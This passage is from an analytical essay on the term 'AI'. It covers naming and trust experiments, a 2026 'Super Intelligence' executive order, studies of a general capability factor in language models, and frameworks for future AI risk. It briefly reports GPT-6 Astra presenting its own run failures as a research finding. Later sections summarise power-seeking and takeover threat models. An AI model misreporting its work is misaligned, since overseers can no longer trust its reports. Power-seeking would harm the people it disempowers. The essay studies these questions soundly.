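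In their second experiment, 622 people each read a short story about a worker named Chris. In one version, Chris works in a factory, and the system tells him which machine part to check, based on how often parts have broken down. In the other, he works in a call center, and the system evaluates his performance from the content and tone of his calls. Some participants read that a human manager made the decision instead. Everyone rated their trust in the decision from 1 to 7.

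| Who or what decides | Evaluating Chris's calls | Assigning maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

When the system evaluated Chris's calls, people trusted it least under the name "artificial intelligence". They trusted it 1.19 points more, or about one standard deviation, when it was called a "sophisticated statistical model". Critics of the name "artificial intelligence", however, fear that it makes people trust systems more. The result is a particular problem for Ted Chiang's suggestion that we say "applied statistics", though the flattering word "sophisticated" may explain part of the difference.

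Langer and colleagues write that people trusted AI less than some of the alternatives "overall", but in the averages this is true only for the call center. In the factory, people trusted the statistical model least, and "artificial intelligence" was in the middle. Each average comes from fewer than fifty people, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The task affected trust far more than the name did. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was about two and a half points higher in the factory than in the call center.

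The choice of name can also change what researchers conclude. Langer and colleagues took their stories from a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee, who called the system an "algorithm" and found no significant difference between people's trust in it and in a manager when the job was assigning work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but with the other four names people trusted the system significantly less than the manager. "Algorithm" was one of those four, so something besides the name must also have differed between the studies.

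Langer and colleagues published these results before ChatGPT existed, and their participants found "artificial intelligence" much less familiar than "computer program". People who now use a chatbot every day may react differently to the name.

The name may also put shoppers off. In 2024 Mesut Cicek and two colleagues reported that people were less willing to buy a product when its description mentioned "artificial intelligence", particularly if the purchase seemed risky.

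### Changing the whole description

Tucker and Rehak also object to sentences in which software thinks, decides or learns. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues, including Bender, tested whether such language makes people trust a product more.

The researchers invented sixteen products and arranged them in eight pairs, such as two drones or two shopping assistants. They wrote a human-like description and a mechanical one for each product, both under eighty words. The human-like descriptions used one of four kinds of language: verbs of thought such as "know", verbs of independent action such as "choose", biological metaphors such as "neurons", or verbs of communication such as "tell". Participants chose between the two products in each pair, one described in human-like language and the other in mechanical language. The researchers ran two rounds with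 different participants, 954 people in all, and changed which products went with which kind of language in the second round.

When people chose the product they would trust for their own use, they picked the human-like description 2,544 times and the mechanical one 2,441 times. This 51 to 49 percent split could easily be due to chance. The result was nearly the same when they chose the product they thought would give users better output.

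A few products were exceptions. People preferred human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants, by about 56 percent to 44. They leaned the same way on both products in each round, though the kind of human-like language changed between rounds, which suggests that the product mattered more than the exact wording. For drones, people preferred mechanical descriptions in the first round but not in the second.

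Many participants said they based their choices on the stakes. One wrote, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people." Others distrusted both products and picked the one that could do less damage. A forced choice like this can show which description people prefer, but not whether human-like language raises or lowers trust in both products at once.

A more recent experiment avoided that problem and used far more text. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into human-like and mechanical versions. In the human-like version, for example, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the mechanical version, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". American participants answered questions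 about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. The analysis included 815 people who had passed reading tests.

The researchers compared the two kinds of wording on thirteen measures, such as whether humans might lose control of AI and whether it would replace experts. They used Bayes factors, which show how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. When they combined the results for the two technologies, twelve of the thirteen measures favored the hypothesis that the wording made no difference. The thirteenth, on whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive.

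Three of the twelve measures concerned blame. Participants read about harms such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility. One mechanical text repeatedly described companies using recommendation systems to influence what people buy, much as Tucker's fourth rule requires. People who read the mechanical texts did not blame developers noticeably more than people who read the human-like ones. This is the best evidence so far on the complaint that human-like language helps companies avoid responsibility, and it counts against a large immediate effect.

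To check whether people's opinions can change in half an hour, Hou and colleagues gave another group articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Those readers ended up with a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favor of a change. They also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, although the questions about it were different before and after the reading, which could account for some of the shift. Reading a few alarming articles can evidently change people's minds.

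Neither experiment tested the name "AI" itself. Inie and colleagues gave some products names like DermAI Scan, and both versions of Hou and colleagues' passage about language models mention "today's AI boom". Both experiments measured only immediate reactions. Hou and colleagues point out that an effect too small to detect in one session could matter if millions of people read such language for years.

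### Telling people that AI is involved

In some experiments, researchers tell people that AI produced something to see whether this changes their opinion of it. These experiments show how people react to the term "AI", but they don't test the effect of renaming the technology.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real dispute in their lives with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with whoever is using it. A notice saying only that they were talking to AI had no significant effect on their opinion of the chatbot. The differences were below 0.08 standard deviations on every measure, perhaps because most people recognize a chatbot without being told. A notice that the chatbot was sycophantic made it seem less objective, so the specific warning changed opinions more than the general word did, as critics of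 "AI" would expect. But the specific warning had little effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed people.

Labeling text as AI-written tends to reduce trust in it slightly. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people gave health information an average trust score of 3.67 when it was labeled as written by AI and 3.80 when it was labeled as written by a human. Some of the labels were false, and regardless of the label, people trusted text from a language model (3.85) more than text by a person (3.62). *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found a similar drop in perceived accuracy among a representative sample of British adults, with few other effects.

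*From tools to thieves* (2025), a survey of the metaphors Americans use for AI, gives critics more support. It found that people increasingly described AI in warm and human-like terms, and that these descriptions went with greater trust in AI and willingness to use it. But a survey can't show which came first, since people who already trust a chatbot may start to call it a friend. Trust and human-like descriptions also don't always go together, since men in the survey trusted AI more than other people did but described it in less human-like terms.

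If the danger is too much trust, these results give little reason to expect that dropping the word "AI" would help. It might even make people more trusting, as "sophisticated statistical model" did at the call center. But less trust doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, since someone who distrusts everything called AI will reject a reliable medical program along with a useless one. Bender's complaint is that the shared name makes such systems hard to tell apart. A better test of that complaint would give officials the same sales pitch with and without the word "AI" and count how many ask for evidence that the product works.

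### The "Super Intelligence" order

Critics of the name "artificial intelligence" mostly want a less impressive one, but President Trump wanted the opposite. According to Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, he announced the change at the United Nations on September 22, 2026, and argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held a vote on Truth Social, his social network, between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", with no option to keep the old name. "Super intelligence" received 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

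On September 29 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. It did not change statutes, and it exempted existing rules, contracts and grants.

The order says that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people began to speak of artificial intelligence. That is doubtful, because the Dartmouth proposal aimed to simulate every feature of intelligence and to build machines that improved themselves. The order also says that the technology now does more than imitate parts of human intelligence. Stanciuc reports that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) makes a similar argument, that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. This criticism is fairer, since the proposal did describe simulating intelligence.

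Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives signed a separate accord on SI. Stanciuc lists Dario Amodei among the signatories, although Amodei had complained two years earlier about the "hype" around "AGI".

The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The statute covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A program that recommends films is therefore a Super Intelligence under the order. As Croxton (2026) explained in *'Super Intelligence'*, "superintelligence", usually written as one word, already had another meaning in the technology industry, where it typically refers to a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. In December,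 Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the order's definition, that ban would include programs that recommend films, which he presumably did not intend.

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sixty days, until November 28, to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. On December 6, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the September definition.

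California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded with his own executive order, dated September 30, under which state agencies will keep using "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, defended both the old name and the narrower meaning of "superintelligence". He predicted that Congress would not say "SI" either, except about a very advanced language model that had reached or nearly reached superintelligence. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts thought "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate.

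On October 8 Trump declared that anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" was "the enemy". His own White House staff were still using the term, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026). The web page with the order on it has a menu item called "Lead the World in AI".

Giella found that officials had mostly complied with the order by December, but inconsistently. On one page, the State Department calls one of its programs a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but half of the twelve projects it listed had "AI" in their names, including the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization (MAESTRO).

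### What the order can show

The order changed the name but not the statutory definition that determines a company's legal duties, so those duties should be the same under either name. The change in usage gives some evidence of how far a government can impose a word. The new name spread quickly through headings and announcements, but much less through the names of existing projects.

The president's use of "Super Intelligence" is much weaker evidence about what people believe. Many Americans strongly like or dislike him, and he also told them that the technology was wonderful. If their opinion of AI changed afterwards, the reason could be the name, the praise, the politics or something AI had done in the meantime. Comparing Californians with other Americans wouldn't isolate the effect of the name, because Californians also read federal websites and differ from other Americans in their politics.

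No published poll appears to have compared the two names. The closest evidence is a count of Google searches by the CNN analyst Harry Enten. EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026) reports that he found "artificial intelligence" ahead in all fifty states. People search for the words they know, so the count shows that the old name is still more familiar, but it doesn't show what either name makes people think.

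A pollster could test the name's effect by asking half of a random sample whether they would trust "artificial intelligence" to check their tax return, and the other half whether they would trust "Super Intelligence". The definition is unchanged, so both names officially refer to the same systems, which would help the comparison. But many people would recognize "Super Intelligence" as Trump's phrase, and some would answer based on their opinion of him.

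## Whether AI performance is general enough to need a general term

Suppose one AI model beats another at mathematics, and a manager wants to know which will write better computer programs. If results in different subjects were unrelated, the mathematics scores would not help, and a list of separate capabilities would include everything worth saying about either model. But if models that do well in one subject tend to do well in others, calling one model "more capable" adds information to the list, because the description also applies to subjects in which nobody has tested the models yet.

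AI models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on others. Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between two rankings. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that whichever of two models is better at mathematics will also be better at coding about three times in four. For two tests in the same category, the figure is about four times in five, so predictions across subjects are only slightly less reliable.

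### Studies of a common factor

Psychologists found g by analyzing correlations between people's test scores, and since 2023 researchers have applied the same methods to language models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found three factors, interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (skill at predicting the next word of a text). *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found one strong general factor. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reported in 2024 that a few dimensions were enough to describe how publicly available models performed on standard benchmarks.

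Newer studies, such as *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), have mostly found a single factor.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Variance explained by the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three, correlated with one another | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general, one narrower | 66% |
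| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | One | 90% |

The first two results conflict less than they seem to. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the tasks in the 2023 study correlated at 0.56 on average. With 27 tasks, that is enough for one principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, to account for at least

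(1 + 26 × 0.56) ÷ 27 = 58 percent

of the total. Burnell and colleagues instead divided the shared variance among three factors, and comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modeling. The same table of scores could have supported a headline about one general ability.

Ilić and Gignac found that a general factor alone fitted their data poorly, so they added a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single general factor on a public Hugging Face leaderboard, but scores on two tests that depend on recalling facts were still related in a way that factor didn't explain. Language models, like people, seem to differ in how much they know as well as in how well they do overall.

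The percentages in the table depend heavily on which tests the researchers chose. The 90 percent comes from five benchmarks, two of them mathematics tests. The five did not include MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, which in the same paper had a correlation of only 0.04 with a coding test called HumanEval. That correlation may be a fluke, since the paper included correlations based on as few as five models. But leaving out a test that correlates weakly with the others makes the general factor look bigger. Similarly, *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found that one component explained 75 percent of the variance across eight tests, all of them in Danish.

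The *ADELE technical blog*, which discusses Zhou and colleagues' ability scales, attributes the conflicting results partly to this problem. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most aspects of human ability, and nobody has done the same for AI. The 156-model study also presents its result as a criticism of the tests, arguing that if ten popular benchmarks all measure much the same thing, developers need different ones.

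### Epoch's index

Epoch AI has turned the general pattern into a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks, using a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model gets a capability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, on the same scale. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Scores rise almost in a straight line around that point and flatten out near zero and 100 percent.

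The method can compare models that have no useful test in common. A test that challenged models in 2023 is too easy for current ones, and a current test would have been too hard for any of the older models. But some models in between have taken both tests, and their scores show how much harder the new one is. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, a score of 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

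Epoch's formula assumes that one scale is enough, so the evidence for a single scale is not the index itself but how well the formula predicts the actual scores, which it does well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written when the index had 39 benchmarks, also checked the data with a method that does not assume a single scale. This check used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The largest component accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight. That share is smaller than in most of the other studies, which makes sense because the tests were more varied, including video games, computer-aided design and office work. Many models had not taken every test, and Epoch filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may have made the pattern look neater than it was.

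A second component was barely large enough to distinguish from chance. Models that scored high on it were relatively good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst looked at the weights and said, "it's Claude." The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits an index of AI performance by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. These differences are small next to the 44 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.2. The general score covers most of what matters when comparing models from different years, but someone choosing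 between two of this autumn's models may care more about the differences between subjects.

### Where the factor might come from

Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. If a school tested all its pupils from age five to fifteen, it would find a strong correlation between spelling and long jump results, because older children are better at both. Among ten-year-olds, the correlation would nearly vanish. Epoch AI warns that its figures have this problem. The models with METR time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank the newer one higher. A benchmark that covers only models from a single year can correlate much less with the others.

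Size has a similar effect. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. About half the variation in comprehension was therefore associated with size. Language models also learn from much the same text, and many entries on public leaderboards are adjusted versions of a few base models. Several hundred such entries are much weaker evidence than several hundred independently built models would be.

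The correlation across tasks can still be useful for prediction. A manager who hears that a model is larger, newer and better at mathematics can reasonably expect it to write better code. But the model's size and release date may account for most of what "more capable" seemed to predict, and they don't help the manager compare two models of the same size released in the same month.

Epoch AI's 2025 article describes two possible explanations for why benchmark scores rise together, both of which would remain even if all models had the same size and age. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything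 and the large companies can afford to build them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives reasons to believe in something like the deep world. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques used in modern AI mostly harness what comes from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki wants companies to track progress by their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better).

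Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be before reinforcement learning, but says it misses the effect of that later stage of training. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report, says that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index called AECI. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, but also scored lower on the index, 137 against 149.

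At least two things therefore raise a model's general score, and a developer can change one without the other. This counts against the simplest version of the deep world, in which better prediction of text explains everything. It doesn't settle how far the benefits of reinforcement learning spread, such as whether a model rewarded for solving mathematics problems also gets better at planning a marketing campaign.

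Epoch AI treats the "Claudiness" component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees better evidence in the money developers spend on specialized training data. A good test would be a benchmark of something unusual that no developer had prepared for. Scores that still followed the general factor would favor the deep world, but outsiders rarely know what developers have prepared for.

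OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. The games are meant to resist preparation, but a developer can practice on games of the same kind, so the score is weaker evidence of general ability than it would be if OpenAI had never heard of the benchmark.

### What the factor cannot say about one model

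Like g in people, a general factor across AI models describes differences within a group, so a single model may be much less general than the factor suggests. If three models scored 80, 90 and 95 out of 100 in mathematics and 1, 2 and 3 out of 100 in drawing, the correlation between the two subjects would be 0.98. A factor analysis would produce a strong general factor, though none of the models can draw. Conversely, identical models would show no general factor even if they could all do any office job, just as identical people would show no g.

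A real weakness shared by all models would be just as invisible. Researchers can find one only by looking at the scores themselves, as METR did when it found that models' time horizons were far shorter for operating a computer by sight than for writing software.

A general factor found by factor analysis supports statements like "Fable 5.2 is generally more capable than Fable 5.1", but not "Fable 5.2 can do anything a person can do". The second statement concerns one model's range and needs a different kind of evidence.

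### Two models with nearly the same score

Epoch's staff gave six models 11 tasks from the staff's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*). This was a good test of how much Epoch's index leaves out. Graders used a rubric listing what a human employee's work would have to get right.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent in that October round. The models did better on clearly defined tasks like data analysis than on open-ended ones. For example, when Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work that scored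 65 percent. It had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt.

In November, Hong tested the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. An employer who chose between them by index score would in effect have been choosing at random, and could have ended up with noticeably worse work.

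The gap needs some caution because there are so few tasks. If there are 11, getting full marks instead of zero on two of them would change the score by slightly more than the 17-point difference. But the index had been wrong in the same direction a month earlier. Using Epoch's revised method, Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99 percent, yet the two models had tied on the work tasks. Both times, Claude did better at Epoch's work than the index suggested. The second component from 2025 would predict this, because its most heavily weighted benchmark, The Agent Company, simulates office work.

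Even when two tests correlate at 0.7, models with the same score on one will often differ on the other. Such a gap is compatible with a strong general factor. It only shows that people shouldn't use a general score as a substitute for testing models on the work they want done.

There is also more than one general score. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, although Astra leads its tests of building 3D scenes and of robotics. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put Astra first on 206 tasks in eleven fields, but call it bad at software engineering. Their fields include chip design and trading, but they left out government and real estate because they expect the best models to matter less there. That choice makes sense for investors but not for a town council.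 Any index has to choose what to test, and when two models are close, that choice can decide which one comes first.

Lewis points out that Epoch's index, like IQ, lacks equal units. An IQ step from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in ability as one from 85 to 100. Nor can anyone convert an index score into an amount of useful work. For example, nobody could have worked out from an index score that Fable 5 would fail more than four fifths of the projects in a test by the Center for AI Safety, which gives models real freelance projects and asks human judges whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 passed on 15.8 percent of the projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 percent. The best result when the test began was 2.5 percent, so the figures are rising quickly,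 and newer models have since replaced all three.

Bender also objects to single scores for people, writing that the idea of "intelligence" rests on race science and on the belief that one number can represent a person's cognitive abilities. The link to race science has little force as an objection to ranking software, because the ranking does not insult anyone or block anyone's education. Her practical worry about single scores also applies to software, because a buyer who sees only the total will not know what the model is bad at.

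### Separate systems or one

Generality can mean that performance correlates across models, or that a single system does many different jobs. Bender denies that "AI" refers to a system of the second kind. She writes that the programs people call AI "are all separate systems", purpose-built even if some use similar components.

The proposal to name specific capabilities suits many AI products. Software that matches a traveler's face to a passport photograph can't translate the passport, and a program that recommends films can't transcribe them. Engineers built each for one task, and its success at that task gives no reason to trust it with another.

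The best-known AI systems are no longer limited to one kind of task. OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as a leading model in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and operating a computer, and shows it designing a circuit board, filling in a tax form and formatting a legal document. The company is advertising its own product, and Lee's figures put Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering. But that dispute is about which general-purpose model is better at one of its many jobs, and nobody doubts that the same model does all of them.

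Mathematics is the most striking case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Lean is a specialized program that only checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, while the name "Claude" also covers models that write software and plan people's holidays.

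In protein design, a general-purpose model has done some work that used to require specialized AI, but it has not replaced all of the specialized systems. A designer has to find a shape that will attach to a chosen target, then a sequence of amino acids that will fold into that shape. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports that 35 of the 322 proteins tested in the laboratory (about 11 percent) attached to their targets. Specialized models helped to supply the sequences and to choose which candidates to test.

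Many scientists use both language models and specialized AI tools. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialized tools like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. They use language models for tasks such as reading, writing and coding, so they often use the two kinds of tool for different parts of the same project.

Bender's claim is easier to defend if it concerns products rather than the models inside them. A company can sell a coding assistant, a tutor and a legal search tool that all run on one model with different instructions and software around it. The maker of Devin, a coding agent, built GPT-6 Astra into its product on the day OpenAI released the model. Devin is purpose-built, although the model it uses is not. Buyers still have to evaluate Devin itself, since a tutor based on Astra could work well even if Devin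 did not. But a fault in Astra may affect every product that uses it, and naming only the products would hide that connection.

Bender would have deeper support in the contingent world, where developers have to train a model separately for law, biology and software. A single model would then combine the results of many purpose-built projects. Someone who used it for all three fields could still call it general-purpose. But people would have less reason to expect it to succeed at a fourth job that its developers had not thought of, and that expectation is much of what "intelligent" adds to "trained for many tasks".

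Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, takes a view between the two positions. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 almost qualifies. "Jagged" refers to the areas where it still falls well behind people. Mollick finds these gaps harder to describe than before because they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts.

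The factor studies and Epoch's index cover only language models and the general-purpose systems built from them. They give good reason to have a general term for how capable such a model is, and Epoch's phrase "general capability" would suffice. But they don't justify a term that also covers the passport scanner, which could not take any of the tests.

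## Reasoning about general systems without the word

Many arguments about AI concern systems that nobody has built yet, and for which there are no benchmark scores. These arguments often begin with a phrase like "once AI is more intelligent than people". Without that phrase, a writer would have to say what such a system could do, and some of the people most concerned about future AI have tried to do so.

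### Naming the effect

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained which kind of AI mattered most to the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder. He called it "transformative AI", meaning roughly AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since this leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed definition. AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

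- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main cause of such a change.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of all wages, unaided and at a similar cost.
- It is itself the main cause of such a change, for instance as a technology for surveillance or as autonomous weapons.

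A system can qualify without matching people at everything. AI that read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enormously and still lack many ordinary human abilities. Karnofsky wanted to include such cases because he saw many possible routes to a transformation, some of which didn't require copying most of what human brains do. He later coined the name PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement") for AI that automates research, and said it might be one system or a collection of them.

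The weakness of the term "transformative AI" is that it describes consequences. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* contrasts it with "AGI" and "superintelligence", which refer to capabilities. An evaluator can't test a new model for effects it hasn't yet had on the world, and the prediction that transformative AI will transform the economy is true by definition. The description based on jobs and wages avoids most of this problem because economists can measure both. The one based on research is less helpful, since people might need decades to agree on which technology drove the change.

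### Naming properties of the system

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wanted to forecast whether AI would permanently disempower humanity. "Transformative AI" was no use to him as a starting point, because a transformation of that kind is "the result, not the cause". He does use "intelligence" when he introduces the subject, but a note invites readers who dislike the word to substitute a list of abilities such as planning, learning and remembering. His main argument concerns systems with three properties:

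- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** the model is accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

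A system can have one of these without the others. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, makes plans, but its model covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan might still not count as a planner if it doesn't use plans to choose its own actions. Carlsmith also points out that translating languages and classifying proteins seem to require neither planning nor strategic awareness, at least at the level AI had reached in 2021.

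The properties are not sharply defined. Carlsmith admits that his standard for capability is imprecise, and he deliberately set it low enough to include some systems too weak to threaten anyone. He knew of no threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubted that there was one. He was also uneasy about "planning", and listed confusion over such abstractions among the most likely ways his argument could mislead.

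*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces strategic awareness with a precondition that is easier to check. An AI system must be aware that it is one and know whether it is in training or in use. Researchers can test this by showing a model records of both situations and asking which is which. But this property is much weaker than strategic awareness, since a model could recognize every test without knowing how to gain power.

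### Naming services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also drops the idea of a single powerful agent. He thinks the usual definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for what the child can learn and an adult for what the adult can do. Learning and competence go together in people, but a company can train a model and then sell copies that no longer learn.

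He describes a growing collection of services in place of an agent. According to LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. An excellent translation program might need to know a lot of history, psychology and engineering, but it would have no use for more computers later. In this picture, generality belongs to the whole collection, which includes services that develop new services. If a customer brings a task that no existing program can do, the development services build one that can.

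Companies may not organize AI this way. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a review of his own report, Drexler concedes that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, whereas one language model can translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He thinks this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercuts his argument that a single general agent would be harder to build. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* similarly criticizes the report for hardly discussing foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses.

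Drexler replies that developers can still give a general model a narrow job. That is true, but safety then depends on the limits of the job, because the model can do more than the job requires. Drexler also warns that models trained on human writing could readily act out the behavior of a dangerous agent. A collection of narrow services may not be safe either. Carlsmith allows that several systems could together make up a planner even if none of them plans, so a collection might have all three of his properties.

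Drexler's more recent vocabulary goes further. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity", and says that it provides "implementation capacity", the ability to design, build, deploy and adapt complex systems on a large scale. The term is useful for economic and military analysis, but it isn't neutral. People don't usually worry about a resource escaping, so those who adopt this vocabulary have to remember to ask whether any of the systems that supply the capacity pursue goals of their own. Drexler considers this question. He accepts that a system that persistently pursued unlimited goals would tend to gather resources and protect itself, but argues that developers can get very high capability without building one.

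### One argument with two kinds of intelligence

A common argument about AI and human extinction has two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, however destructive.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both premises but think that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, it means an ability like ours, but greater, across all subjects. In the premise about goals, it means skill at achieving whatever goal a system is given. A system with the first kind of intelligence could reflect on its goals, as people do, and might give up a terrible one. Programs with only the second kind already play chess and Go better than any person without threatening anyone.

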